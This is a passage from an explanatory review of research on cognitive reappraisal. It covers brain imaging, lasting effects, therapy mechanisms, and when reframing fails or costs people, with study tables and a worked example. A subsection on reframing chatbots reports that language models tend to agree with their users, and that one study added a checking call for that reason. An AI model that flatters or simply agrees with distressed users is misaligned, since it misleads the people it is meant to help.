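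In that study, researchers used repeated magnetic pulses to make the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex more active, then scanned people with functional MRI during a reappraisal task. After stimulation, activity in the amygdala and insula was lower when people reappraised the pictures, but not when they just looked at them. If the pulses had simply calmed people or dulled their attention, activity should have fallen in both conditions. Carvalho calls the study some of the clearest causal evidence for the textbook account.

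Stimulation also strengthened the link between the ventrolateral region and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies near the midline and connects to the amygdala. The researchers suggested that the ventromedial region acts as a relay. Buhle and colleagues had found no consistent increase in activity there during reappraisal. Both results could be right, because two regions can become more closely synchronised without either becoming more active on average.

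The stimulation study and the finding that reappraisal leaves the amygdala unchanged may both be right, though they seem to conflict. The study shows what can happen when researchers artificially boost a prefrontal region, and people who reappraise without stimulation may not activate that region strongly enough to have the same effect. The stimulation result comes from one experiment, and the history of the amygdala finding is a good reason to wait for a larger one before relying on it.

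Successful stimulation also does not show that a weak prefrontal cortex was the original problem. Sicorello and colleagues point out that stimulating different parts of the brain can produce similar improvements in patients. A treatment aimed at one region may work by changing a whole network.

### Within one person and between people

The evidence is much stronger when researchers compare the same person in different conditions. Decoders can estimate quite accurately how bad someone feels from one picture to the next. Amygdala activity also rises and falls with a person's negative feelings, though less closely. This is compatible with the amygdala's lack of response to reappraisal. A gory picture may produce more distress and more amygdala activity than a mild one, while reappraising the gory picture reduces only the distress.

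Most comparisons of this kind also find more activity in some prefrontal regions during reappraisal, and often in regions involved in language. In the October 2026 experiment with 21 people, trying to feel less negative activated the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the middle temporal gyrus, which helps people process meaning. Participants may have been putting a new interpretation into words, but this activity doesn't distinguish a helpful interpretation from any other verbal thought.

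These findings do not apply to differences between people, partly because of the task's design. For the two Pittsburgh samples, Sicorello and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in responses to negative pictures came from stable differences between participants.

| Measure | Between people | Within the same person |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings** | 7–8% | 92–93% |
| **Amygdala activity** | 60–64% | 36–40% |
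| **Activity in the regulatory network** | 56–62% | 38–44% |

Ratings varied mainly from picture to picture, and participants' average ratings were similar. Researchers have refined the task to produce a reliable effect in nearly everyone, which leaves few differences between people to explain. Brain activity differed greatly between participants, but much of that difference probably comes from blood flow and other influences unrelated to emotion. Two people may also feel the same relief with different patterns of brain activity.

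A clinician therefore can't scan Ana, see little prefrontal activity and conclude that she is bad at reappraising. Carvalho cites a review of 32 clinical studies that identified weak prefrontal activity during reappraisal as a deficit shared by several disorders. But a later meta-analysis of 35 studies, which she also cites, found no region where patients' activity was reliably lower after the standard statistical correction, though it found greater activity in the amygdala and left insula. Sicorello and colleagues studied only healthy volunteers, and stronger links could appear in samples that include people with severe difficulties.

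Some researchers also measure how closely activity in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex rises and falls together during reappraisal, which may reveal more than the size of the response in one region. A meta-analysis of 15 such studies found consistent links between the amygdala and three prefrontal regions, although this method can't show which region influences the other.

Wang and colleagues instead looked at gradients, which arrange brain regions on a scale by how similar their connections are. One major gradient runs from regions that handle sight, touch and movement to those involved in abstract thought. In *How the brain copes with bad times*, Gowin and Sheller (2026) explain that the analysis points to a key dimension related to how people feel. Because the analysis describes the pattern across the brain, a uniform rise in the signal should affect it less than it would affect a measure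 of the amygdala alone. Researchers would still have to show that the pattern predicts relief in people whose scans they did not use to find it, a test that the decoder of reappraisal ability failed.

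## Does reframing have lasting effects in daily life and therapy?

In the picture task, Ben has to feel better about the man on the stretcher for only a few seconds, and he may never see the photograph again. Outside the laboratory, upsetting situations and reminders of them tend to recur. Maya may apply for another job next month, or walk past the architecture firm on her way to work. If the shame returns and she has to reframe the rejection each time, reframing gives her temporary relief but doesn't change how the rejection affects her. Therapists hope for a lasting change, because their patients eventually have to cope without them.

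### Showing the same pictures again

To test how long the effects of reappraisal last, researchers ask people to reappraise some pictures and just look at others, then show all of them again without instructions. Most pictures upset people less with repetition, so researchers need to compare the reappraised pictures with ones that participants saw equally often but never reappraised. Because participants aren't told to feel less on the second viewing, they are less likely to report what they think the researchers expect. But some may remember the earlier instruction and try to be consistent.

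In *The temporal dynamics of emotion regulation*, Thiruchselvam, Blechert and colleagues (2011) compared reappraisal with distraction by measuring the late positive potential, a brain wave that is larger for emotionally significant pictures. Distraction reduced the wave sooner than reappraisal did. But when people saw the pictures again, the ones they had distracted themselves from produced a larger wave than the ones they had just watched, while the ones they had reappraised did not.

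This fits the process model, since distraction leaves the meaning of a picture unchanged. But distracted people also took in less of the picture, so the larger wave may reflect interest in a partly seen image rather than distress. The result is also better evidence that distraction has a drawback than that reappraisal has a lasting benefit. *Regulating the blink* reports that the second viewing in this study came 30 minutes after the first, and that earlier reappraisal no longer affected people's ratings. Its own experiment did find a lasting effect on ratings, possibly because the two studies collected their first ratings differently.

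In *Previously reappraised*, MacNamara, Ochsner and Hajcak (2011) found that interpreting pictures differently had a large effect on how students rated them half an hour later, but the researchers supplied the interpretations. The 29 students saw 50 unpleasant and 50 neutral pictures and heard a description before each one. Before a picture of a plane, for instance, a student might hear either that people were boarding an early flight or that terrorists had targeted the plane with a bomb. The students later saw the pictures again without descriptions and rated them from 1 to 9. They hadn't rated them the first time, so they couldn't just repeat an earlier answer.

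| | After a neutral description | After a negative description |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral pictures: pleasantness** | 5.28 | 3.52 |
| **Unpleasant pictures: pleasantness** | 3.47 | 2.55 |
| **Neutral pictures: intensity of emotion** | 2.25 | 4.08 |
| **Unpleasant pictures: intensity of emotion** | 4.50 | 5.24 |

Neutral pictures with a grim description seemed about as unpleasant as unpleasant pictures with a harmless one. Across both kinds of picture, the descriptions changed each rating by a d of about 1.4 (calculated from the published tests, using the standard deviation of the differences).

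In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, other students rated these pictures immediately after hearing the descriptions. The descriptions changed their intensity ratings by 2.05 points, compared with 1.28 after half an hour. The effect on pleasantness ratings hardly faded (1.53 points immediately and 1.34 after half an hour).

The effect was less clear in the brain recordings. The late positive potential over the centre of the scalp was larger for unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, but the earlier descriptions did not change it. Negative descriptions increased only a wave at the back of the head, about a second after the picture appeared. Students whose ratings changed more did not show a larger change in this wave.

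Every picture had a description, so we can't tell how much the neutral descriptions calmed people and how much the negative ones upset them. The descriptions also gave students a fact to remember, while Maya has only her own theory about the temporary worker.

### A week later

In *Getting Over It*, Denny, Inhoff and colleagues (2015) had participants generate their own reappraisals and extended the delay to a week. On the first day, participants viewed 36 negative pictures with detachment and just looked at another 36, seeing each picture three times. The next day, in a scanner, they repeated the task once for each picture and also reappraised or just looked at new pictures once each. A week later, they returned to the scanner and viewed half of the pictures for two seconds each, mixed with some they had never seen.

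Denny and colleagues analysed data from 17 people. Part of the right amygdala responded less to negative pictures that participants had reappraised four times than to all the other negative pictures, including those they had only looked at four times. A single reappraisal had no detectable effect. The prefrontal region most typical of reappraisal was no more active for pictures reappraised four times than for those only looked at four times. The researchers took this to mean that people no longer had to control their response, because the pictures' emotional value had changed.

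A study of seventeen people is too small to settle this, especially since much larger studies have found no average fall in amygdala activity even during reappraisal. For one of their tests, the researchers also chose the part of the amygdala where pictures reappraised four times produced less activity than those reappraised once. Choosing it this way exaggerates the effect, so the study gives no reliable estimate of its size (d). The researchers didn't ask participants how they felt after a week, so we don't know whether the pictures upset them less.

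Results from similar studies conflict. Denny and colleagues cite *The Temporal Dynamics of Voluntary Emotion Regulation* (Walter, von Kalckreuth and colleagues, 2009), a study of healthy women, as evidence that amygdala activity can stay lower for 10 to 15 minutes. But *Should we keep some distance from distancing?* (2021), which had data from 30 people on later viewings, found that the amygdala responded more to pictures from which participants had distanced themselves, both ten minutes and a week later. This happened even with neutral pictures, so distress is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Participants had actively allowed their emotions when viewing the comparison pictures, which may have helped them get used to those pictures. *Short- and long-term effects of emotion up- and down-regulation* reports no overall effect of earlier regulation on the amygdala after a week.

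*Should we keep some distance from distancing?* also describes a study by Hermann and colleagues in which people felt less emotion a week after reinterpreting pictures, although their amygdala activity was higher. Amygdala activity may therefore be as poor a measure of reappraisal's lasting effects as it is of the immediate ones. Ratings give some support for an effect lasting from half an hour to a week, but participants' ratings may be influenced by remembering what they were supposed to feel.

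### Practice and brief instruction

Practice might also make people better at reappraising things they have never seen before. In 2014, Denny and Ochsner reported an experiment in which people practised distancing or reinterpretation on pictures over several sessions, while a control group viewed the pictures without trying to regulate their feelings. Negative feelings fell more in the distancing group than in the control group, even when people viewed pictures without trying to regulate their feelings. The distancing group also reported less stress in daily life. The reinterpretation group did not show these wider benefits, perhaps because distancing is easier to transfer to new situations.

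A plan made in advance may also help. *Automatic Reappraisal-Based Implementation Intention Produces Early and Sustainable Emotion Regulation Effects* describes an experiment in which people made an "if-then" plan to reappraise, along the lines of "if I see blood, I'll look at it as a doctor would". During the first viewing, the plan lowered disgust ratings about as well as deliberate reappraisal did. It also reduced the late positive potential throughout the period measured, whereas deliberate reappraisal's effect on it was no longer significant after a statistical correction. The plan's effects lasted into the second viewing better than those of deliberate reappraisal.

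One short exercise may not be enough to form a habit. In *Effects of Reappraisal and Self-Compassion Expressive Writing on Emotion Regulation*, a single 15-minute writing session did not change how much people said they used reappraisal or suppression.

But brief instruction can help a wide range of people in the short term. In the 87-country pandemic experiment, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups and analysed data from 21,644 of them. The reconstrual group learned to think, for example, that washing their hands and keeping their distance were simple ways to protect themselves. The repurposing group learned to look for good that might come of the situation, such as finding out who mattered most to them. There were two control groups. One reflected on their thoughts and feelings as they unfolded, and the other responded naturally. Everyone rated their feelings about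 news photographs of the pandemic, their mood afterwards, and their feelings about the pandemic as a whole.

Both kinds of reappraisal reduced negative emotion and increased positive emotion on all of these measures. Reappraisal reduced negative responses to the photographs by a statistically significant amount in 33 of the 37 countries with more than 200 participants, and no country showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Reappraisal did not reduce people's intentions to protect their health, though the researchers had worried that calmer people might take fewer precautions.

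Wang and colleagues included the reflection group so that people in a control condition would also expect their strategy to help. This may not have worked, because few people would expect to feel better after a reflection like "I really wish we could find a vaccine soon", which was one of the samples. On one measure, the reflection group reported more negative emotion than the people who responded naturally.

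Participants' expectations were probably most similar in the two reappraisal groups, so the comparison between those groups is the least open to a demand effect. The researchers predicted that reconstrual would reduce negative emotion more and that repurposing would increase positive emotion more. Each prediction held on only one of three measures, so the two groups showed no consistent difference. The main results show that reappraisal helps in many countries, but they concern feelings soon after the instruction and don't show that the benefit lasts.

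### Choices and political attitudes

If reappraisal really changes emotions, it should also change decisions that depend on them. Many people refuse fair or even favourable bets because losses affect them more than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. A simple model of a coin toss is

value = ½ × gain − ½ × λ × loss

where λ (lambda) is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Suppose that someone could win $150 or lose $100. If λ is 2, the bet is worth 75 − 100 = −25 to them, and they refuse it. If λ falls to 1.2, the bet is worth 75 − 60 = 15, and they accept.

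Sokol-Hessner, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion*, asked people to make choices about gambles with real money. Sometimes participants considered each gamble on its own, and sometimes they treated it as one of many, as a professional trader might. Thinking like a trader reduced their loss aversion. It also reduced their skin conductance response to losses relative to gains, which would have been hard to fake.

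However, the instruction may have changed people's reasoning as well as their emotions. Wins and losses tend to even out over many favourable gambles, so someone who thinks about the whole series has a good reason to accept more of them, regardless of how they feel. The skin conductance results suggest that losses also became less arousing, but they don't show that the lower arousal changed people's choices.

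Other researchers have tested whether reappraisal changes political attitudes. Eran Halperin and colleagues (2013) trained Israeli students to respond to upsetting pictures like scientists, in a detached and analytic way, then showed them material about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that was designed to make them angry. Compared with a control group, the trained students felt less negative emotion, supported conciliatory policies more and supported aggressive ones less. In a second study, about the Palestinian bid for recognition at the United Nations, Halperin's team found differences in attitudes a week after the training and again five months later, a much longer period than in any of the picture studies.

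Hurtado-Parrado, Sierra-Puentes and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia*, repeated the laboratory experiment in the week before Colombia's 2016 referendum on a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. They trained 54 students in reappraisal and told another 54 to respond naturally. Both groups watched a four-minute presentation about the FARC's violence. The researchers then introduced the attitude questions as a separate study so that students would be less likely to guess the purpose.

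| | Reappraisal | Control | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative emotion** (10 to 50) | 19.76 | 23.46 | 0.47 |
| **Support for conciliatory statements** (1 to 6) | 4.88 | 4.56 | 0.33 |
| **Support for aggressive statements** (1 to 6) | 3.36 | 3.42 | Not significant |

The effect on conciliatory statements was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.043). In the usual two-tailed test, p would be about 0.09. The result is therefore weak support for only part of the Israeli finding. The researchers also excluded 31 students who had experienced traumatic events such as witnessing a murder, so the results may not apply to people the conflict had hurt most.

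### Chatbots that guide reframing

Most people who reframe their troubles have no experimenter or therapist to help them. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested whether a chatbot could help instead. They randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain to either a chatbot session and a survey or the survey alone.

The chatbot, called *overit*, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a session usually lasted about 20 minutes. It asked what had happened and looked for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough". It then asked about the evidence for and against the belief, raised other explanations, and asked the person what had changed in their thinking. Language models tend to agree with their users, so the researchers used a second call to the model after each message to check the chatbot's progress, such as whether it had challenged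 the belief yet.

The table shows how far scores on a breakup distress scale fell from a starting average of about 36, among people who answered the follow-up surveys.

| | Chatbot | Survey only | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After 7 days** | 9.23 | 3.68 | 5.55 | −0.70 |
| **After about a month** | 9.84 | 7.26 | 2.58 | −0.26 |

The chatbot group's advantage shrank by more than half because the control group kept improving, not because the chatbot group relapsed. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. They planned only the seven-day comparison in advance, and a third of the participants did not complete that survey.

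The comparison with a survey can't show that reframing caused the benefit. People in the chatbot group also told their story, received sympathetic replies and spent longer thinking about the breakup. They probably expected the session to help. The app showed them a "breakup recovery score", which the control group didn't see. To isolate reframing, the researchers propose comparing *overit* with a chatbot that offers support but doesn't challenge beliefs.

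The chatbot may have helped partly by prompting sudden insights. People who had talked to it were more likely to report an "aha moment", and those who reported one improved more. In a mediation analysis, insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. One person realised they had been blaming themselves for a relationship in which somebody else had failed them. But people who already felt better may have been more inclined to call a thought an insight, and the chatbot had asked users to say what they had realised, which may also have led them to report insights.

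Menzel and colleagues based the conversation partly on the theory of memory reconsolidation. In this theory, recalling a painful memory makes it changeable for a few hours, during which a contradictory experience can rewrite it. If the conversation rewrites the memory, the relief should last. If reappraisal instead leaves the old memory intact, distress may return when the person stops using the new interpretation. The month's results fit either account, because ordinary reframing can also have lasting effects. In a better test, some people would have the conversation soon after recalling the memory, and others would have it after those few hours had passed.

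Two other studies from 2026 had no control group. In one, *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues asked 100 employees of a technology company to discuss a stressful situation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Their stress ratings fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. Stress could easily fall this much without reframing, because people who start at a stressful moment tend to calm down, and writing about a problem may itself help.

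The chatbot in that study asked questions but left users to find their own interpretations. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o do the reframing. Twenty-eight people wrote about a stressful experience and then read the model's more constructive version. Most felt less negative emotion, but the new account seemed less authentic and less their own. This may limit how long the relief lasts. Maya, for example, is unlikely to keep using an explanation of her rejection that sounds like somebody else's. The study couldn't test this because it lasted only one session.

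### Reframing and cognitive restructuring

A chatbot that asks about evidence prompts the user to check whether a belief is true, as in Beck's cognitive restructuring. Participants in the picture task, by contrast, can decide without evidence that the injured man will recover. If Maya checks her belief that she always fails interviews, she might find that she does interview badly, and the next step would then be practice rather than a kinder interpretation.

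Bhattacharjee and colleagues' questions show how cognitive restructuring differs from reframing. They asked whether the event justified the intensity of the person's thoughts and feelings, which is part of cognitive restructuring. They then asked how the person would respond if they saw the event as a challenge rather than a threat, which is reframing. A person can often answer this second question without deciding whether their reaction was justified.

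The benefit of a revised belief should last longer than that of a momentary reframe. The reframe has to work only while the person is upset, but a revised belief should also affect how they appraise future events. Maya, for example, will go into her next interview expecting something different. Because of this difference, laboratory evidence that reappraisal lowers ratings doesn't show that restructuring works, nor does a successful course of therapy show that patients have become better at reappraising pictures.

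Cognitive therapy for depression seems to have lasting effects. In a 2005 trial, Steven Hollon and colleagues followed patients who had improved with either cognitive therapy or medication. Within a year of stopping treatment, about 31 per cent of the therapy patients relapsed, compared with about 76 per cent of those who stopped medication. But therapy patients also receive encouragement, a plan for each day and regular contact with a therapist, so the lasting benefit may not come from reframing their thoughts.

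### Does changing beliefs explain why therapy works?

In 1996, Neil Jacobson and colleagues tested which components of cognitive therapy mattered. They randomly assigned 150 people with major depression to three treatments. The first was *behavioural activation*, in which patients plan and carry out activities likely to be rewarding. The second added work on automatic thoughts, such as "nobody will ever hire me". The third, full cognitive therapy, also addressed deeper beliefs, such as "I'm worthless".

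Full therapy did no better than either of the shorter versions, at the end of treatment or six months later. If the therapy worked mainly by changing beliefs, the full version should have worked best. The therapists were experienced in cognitive therapy and favoured it, so a lack of skill or enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the result.

The trial is strong evidence that patients can recover without direct work on their beliefs. Beliefs may still matter, because behavioural activation changed negative thinking as much as full cognitive therapy did. A patient who thinks "nobody wants to see me" may drop the belief after an enjoyable evening with friends gives them evidence against it, even if the therapist never mentions it. With about 50 people per group, the trial could also have missed a modest advantage for the full treatment.

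Longmore and Worrell (2007), in *Do we need to challenge thoughts in cognitive behavior therapy?*, considered this result alongside two other problems. Many patients improve in the first few weeks, probably before the therapist has done much to challenge their thoughts. Patients' beliefs also did not seem to change before their symptoms did. They concluded there was little evidence that challenging thoughts adds to the effect of therapy.

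The argument from early improvement is the weaker of the two. Therapists often explain in the first session that thoughts affect feelings, so a patient may begin to question a belief that evening. But early improvement could equally come from hope or relief at having found help. The order of change matters more, since a belief that changes only after a person recovers can't have caused the recovery.

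In *Cognitive restructuring and psychotherapy outcome*, Ezawa and Hollon (2023) combined four studies with 353 patients and found that patients tended to do better when sessions included more restructuring (a correlation of 0.35). This is a sizeable association for therapy research, but four studies are few. The correlation may also arise because therapists find it easier to work on beliefs with patients who are already improving or who like to analyse their thoughts. Jacobson's trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning who received the technique.

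In some studies of cognitive therapy, patients' thinking changed before their depression improved. In 1990, Robert DeRubeis and colleagues reported that changes in beliefs during the first half of treatment predicted later improvement in depressed patients who received cognitive therapy, but not in those who took medication. Tang and DeRubeis (1999) studied patients whose depression improved suddenly between two sessions. Recordings showed that these patients' beliefs changed more in the session just before the improvement than in earlier sessions. The timing fits Beck's theory, although something else, such as good news at work, could change a patient's beliefs first and their mood a few days later.

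These studies measured beliefs rather than skill at reappraisal. Goldin and colleagues (2012) came closer to measuring skill by asking 75 people with social anxiety how confident they were in their ability to reappraise. Those who received cognitive behavioural therapy gained more confidence than those on a waiting list, and this increase statistically accounted for much of their improvement. But confidence can rise without any change in skill, because people who feel less anxious in social situations may reasonably conclude that they have become better at managing anxiety.

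Randomly assigning patients to the technique doesn't fully solve the problem, because patients in Jacobson's trial changed their beliefs even without it. Researchers would also need to measure beliefs, reappraisal and symptoms every few days to see which tends to change first within the same patient.

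## When does reappraisal fail or do harm?

People who reframe on their own are often in the middle of the upsetting event, and they may settle on any interpretation that makes them feel better. Patients in therapy have weeks to revise a belief and someone to help them check the result. Brett Ford and Allison Troy's *Reappraisal Reconsidered* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of problem. A person may try to reframe and fail, or may succeed and lose something useful along with the emotion.

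### Starting late in a sad film

Sheppes and Meiran (2007), in *Better Late Than Never?*, tested whether reappraisal still works once a sad film is well under way. They showed 90 students a four-minute documentary about Holocaust survivors whose families had abandoned them in a mental institution. Subtitles told the reappraisal group to watch objectively, like a scientist examining the film. A distraction group had to think about something neutral, such as migrating birds, and a control group just kept watching. The subtitles appeared just before the film, or 37 or 114 seconds into it.

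Afterwards the students rated their sadness and general mood, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 9. Students who began reappraising before the film averaged 5.1, those who began at 37 seconds averaged 5.0, and those who began at 114 seconds averaged 6.2, closer to the control group's 6.8. Each reappraisal group had only ten people, and the difference between starting at 37 and 114 seconds was borderline (p = 0.054). Distraction worked about equally well whenever it began.

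Late starters also had less time to reappraise, which could explain the result. In another experiment, with 80 students, Sheppes and Meiran varied the starting time and the time spent reappraising separately. Students watched freely for either 38 or 190 seconds, then reappraised for either one minute or three and a half. Those who started early felt better by about 0.9 standard deviations (calculated from the published test), however long they reappraised. Late starters who had only a minute felt no better than the control group, but students who distracted themselves for that same minute did feel better than the control group. Late starters with more time seemed to recover somewhat, but this result was borderline too.

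In the last experiment, Sheppes and Meiran dealt with demand effects by telling students that reappraisal works *better* when people start late. They then measured how quickly the students could recall happy events from their own lives, which is harder in a sad mood. A third group watched a comedy. Each group had seven people.

| | Early reappraisal | Late reappraisal | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
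| **Negative feeling** (1 to 9) | 5.4 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| **Seconds to first happy memory** | 10.5 | 25.3 | 11.5 |
| **Happy memories recalled** | 8.9 | 5.7 | 9.3 |

The difference in ratings disappeared, so expectations probably influence what people report in such experiments. The difference in memory remained, and Sheppes and Meiran took it as evidence that late starters really were sadder. But early reappraisers recalled happy events as fast as the comedy group did, even though they felt much worse, so recall speed doesn't follow mood closely. Late starters may have been slow because reappraising had tired them.

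A late start would hurt reappraisal but not distraction because someone who reappraises has to keep attending to the film while replacing one interpretation of it with another. By the third minute, the viewer has built up a detailed sad interpretation, and each new scene brings it back to mind. Sheppes and Meiran compare this to switching between two tasks, which is harder when people have long associated the material in front of them with the old task. Distraction, such as thinking about birds, only adds a second train of thought that dilutes the sad one, so the viewer doesn't have to replace it.

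Researchers began with the idea of a "point of no return" after which reappraisal cannot work, but softened it because people who started late showed signs of recovery when they had more time. In the picture task, people can also reappraise successfully after looking at a photograph for four or eight seconds. The difficulty seems to arise when a story develops over minutes.

### What people choose when emotions are strong

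A late start intensifies an emotion only indirectly, because the viewer also learns more of the story. *Emotion-Regulation Choice* (Sheppes and colleagues, 2011) varied intensity directly and let people choose their own strategy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Distract Yourself or Think It Over?* gives the example of a patient in a dentist's waiting room, who can use distraction by reading about celebrity breakups, or reappraisal by thinking that the root canal will improve their health and soon be over.

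Participants chose how to deal with unpleasant pictures in two of the experiments and with electric shocks in the third. They leaned towards reappraisal when the picture or shock was mild and towards distraction when it was strong. The samples were tiny, with 20, 20 and 16 people, but *Identifying the determinants of emotion regulation choice*, a review by Matthews, Webb and colleagues (2021), reports very large correlations between intensity and choice (0.83, 0.85 and 0.61). The same review is the source of the average correlation of 0.61 across 51 tests. Specker, Sheppes and Nickerson note that other laboratories have found the same preference with words and sounds.

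Matthews and colleagues list individual results ranging from 0.04 to 0.94, so intensity matters far more in some experiments than in others. Choices also depended on whether people wanted short-term or longer-term benefits, and on whether the experimenter had preset one strategy as the default. Intensity may matter less outside the laboratory. *Emotion regulation strategy usage in a quasi naturalistic context* (2023) reports that intensity did not predict which strategy visitors to a haunted house used. Most laboratory experiments first train participants in two strategies to choose between, but these visitors had no such training.

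People's choices are also weak evidence of what works. Someone may avoid reappraising a gory picture because it looks like hard work, even if it would help. Adamczyk (2024) cites brain recordings as more direct evidence that reappraisal works less well at high intensity. A brain wave called the late positive potential is larger when people reappraise intense pictures than when they distract themselves. But this wave tracks a picture's significance more than the viewer's distress, so people could feel much better and still produce a large one.

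Ortner, Ste Marie and Corno (2016), in *Cognitive Costs of Reappraisal Depend on Both Emotional Stimulus Intensity*, even found that reappraisal lowered the reported strength of people's feelings more for intense pictures than for mild ones. This may simply be because feelings that start stronger can drop further. Overall, the evidence suggests that strong emotion makes people less willing to reappraise and makes reappraisal harder when they have little time. It doesn't show that reappraisal stops working above some level of distress.

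### Mental effort

A memory test taken after reappraisal can miss the effort people make while they look for a new interpretation. Reappraisal seemed almost effortless in early experiments because it mostly spared memory, while suppression did not.

Ortner and colleagues measured that effort by giving 100 students a second task to do at the same time. One second after each picture appeared, the students heard a tone and pressed a button to show whether it was high or low. If reappraising uses attention, they should respond more slowly while doing it. The table shows how much slower the 83 students in this analysis were when they reappraised than when they just looked at the pictures.

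| | Mild pictures | Intense pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Unpleasant** | No significant cost | 58 ms |
| **Pleasant** | 68 ms | 40 ms |

Reappraising unpleasant pictures appeared to take extra effort only when the pictures were intense, which fits Sheppes and Meiran's explanation. But this pattern was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the results for pleasant pictures don't fit it. Ortner and colleagues suggest that a mild, pleasant scene, such as a footbridge over a river, is already so close to neutral that people struggle to find a more neutral way to see it. If so, some of the effort goes into finding a new interpretation as well as holding off the old one.

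Suppression did not slow the students at all, which reverses the result of the memory experiments. The timing of the tone may explain this. After one second, people who reappraise are still searching for an interpretation, while people who suppress may not yet have much expression to hide. Gross claimed that reappraisal takes little effort *once the new interpretation is in place*, and a test this early cannot refute that. Sheppes and Meiran's first experiment produced an unexpected result that is harder to reconcile with the claim. Students who began reappraising before the film remembered less of its last scene than the control group did, perhaps because a detached view had become hard to keep up after two minutes.

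The effort of reappraising might also leave people with less self-control afterwards. Ortner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who began to reappraise late in a sad film did worse on a later Stroop task, where they had to name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word. This finding is tentative because it relies on the idea that self-control runs down with use. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested that idea in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect.

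If reappraisal takes mental effort, it should bring more relief to people with more capacity for that effort. Pe, Raes and Kuppens (2013), in *The Cognitive Building Blocks of Emotion Regulation*, studied *updating*, the ability to replace what one is holding in mind with newer information. To reappraise, someone who fails an exam and thinks "I'm not good enough" has to replace that thought with another. To measure updating, the researchers showed students a series of positive and negative words and had them judge whether each word had the same emotional tone, positive or negative, as the word two places earlier.

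Among 221 students, those who said they reappraised often also reported less negative emotion, but only if they were good at updating. When the researchers left out students who had skipped many of the words, the difference between good and poor updaters was no longer significant.

In a further study, 95 students answered questions on a palmtop computer ten times a day for a week. When Pe and colleagues adjusted for how much people were regulating their emotions in general, reappraisal went with a slight fall in anger and anxiety, and the fall was larger in good updaters. Without that adjustment, each extra point of reappraisal on a 100-point scale went with a rise in anger and anxiety of 0.04 points in good updaters and 0.11 in poor ones. People were probably reframing because something had upset them, as in Ruth and Omar's diaries. Updating made no difference for sadness. Both studies are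 correlational, so good updaters may differ from others in ways that matter more than updating.

Practice may make reappraisal take less effort. Students in Ortner's study who said they reappraised often in daily life slowed down less and reported more relief, but they were still slower when reappraising than when just looking.

### Problems that can be fixed

The problems described so far are that reappraisal can fail or be tiring. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) looked at what happens to people who are good at it. They measured how well each of 170 people could reduce their sadness by reappraising in the laboratory. They also measured how much stress each person had been under, how much the person could have controlled it, and how depressed they were.

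Skill at reappraising was associated with less depression among people whose stress was uncontrollable, such as a relative's illness, but with more depression among people whose stress was controllable, such as trouble at work that they could have done something about. The researchers suggest that skilled reappraisers may put up with problems they could solve.

For example, suppose Hannah's upstairs neighbour plays loud music every night, and her distress is 8 out of 10. If she tells herself that he's young and will soon grow out of it, her distress falls to 5. She could also ask him to stop. Because she would dread the conversation, her distress would be 9 for the first two evenings, but if he agreed, it would be 1 for the rest. The table adds up her distress over 30 evenings.

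| What Hannah does | Calculation | Total distress |
|---|---|---|
| Only reframes | 30 × 5 | 150 |
| Asks, and he stops | (2 × 9) + (28 × 1) | 46 |
| Asks, he refuses, and she then reframes | (2 × 9) + (28 × 5) | 158 |

Asking costs her 8 points if it fails and saves her 104 if it works. If p is the chance that he agrees, asking is the better choice when

46p + 158(1 − p) < 150

which is true whenever p is more than about 7 per cent. If the noise came from a new motorway, p would be close to zero and she might as well reframe at once. With the neighbour, reframing first is a mistake if it makes the noise just bearable enough that she never asks. It would be more useful for her to reframe the *conversation*, for example by reminding herself that he may have no idea she can hear him.

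The numbers are invented. Troy and colleagues' results don't show that people became depressed by this route, because they measured everything over the same period and depression may have influenced how people saw their stress. They also measured ability, and a person who can reappraise well doesn't necessarily do it often. Haines and colleagues (2016) instead measured use of reappraisal in a diary study and found a compatible pattern. People with greater well-being reappraised more in situations they saw as less controllable, while people with lower well-being tended to do the reverse.

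### Political action and moral judgement

Hannah's annoyance would motivate her to go upstairs. Anger and worry can also drive political action, so people who calm themselves may do less about the problem. Ford and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Is Personal*, asked 198 Americans to keep a diary of political events for two weeks, and another 811 to keep one for three weeks. Political events mostly made people feel bad, and on those days they were also more motivated to take action, such as protesting or volunteering. When people reappraised or distracted themselves, they felt better but were less motivated to act. An experiment with 1,277 people, in which the researchers assigned the strategies, supported the same trade-off.

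Reappraisal doesn't always weaken motivation. In the 87-country pandemic experiment, it reduced negative emotion without reducing people's intentions to protect their health. People may need less distress to wash their hands than to join a protest, and one of the reframes was a reminder that handwashing works. Whether less action is harmful also depends on the action. The Israeli students in Halperin's study became less supportive of aggressive policies when they reappraised, which many people would call a benefit.

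Reappraisal may also affect moral judgement. In *Liberating Reason From the Passions*, Feinberg and colleagues (2012) gave people stories about harmless acts that most people find disgusting. Those who tended to reappraise were less likely to condemn the acts on instinct. In the last of three studies, some people practised reappraisal during an upsetting film while others just watched it. Those who had practised reappraisal then reacted less strongly to the stories and made fewer instinctive judgements.

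Feinberg and colleagues saw this as freeing people to reason, which is fair when an act is repellent but harmless. But disgust or guilt can also be a response to real harm. A manager who has treated an employee unfairly could stop feeling guilty by deciding that the employee will learn from the experience, and then never apologise. The same problem arises in the ancient example of Alcibiades, who wept over his own faults. A Stoic would have wanted him to reform rather than feel better. The experiments show that reappraisal can change moral judgements, but they did not test cases like these, so they do not show that it makes people behave worse.

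### Reframes that people don't believe

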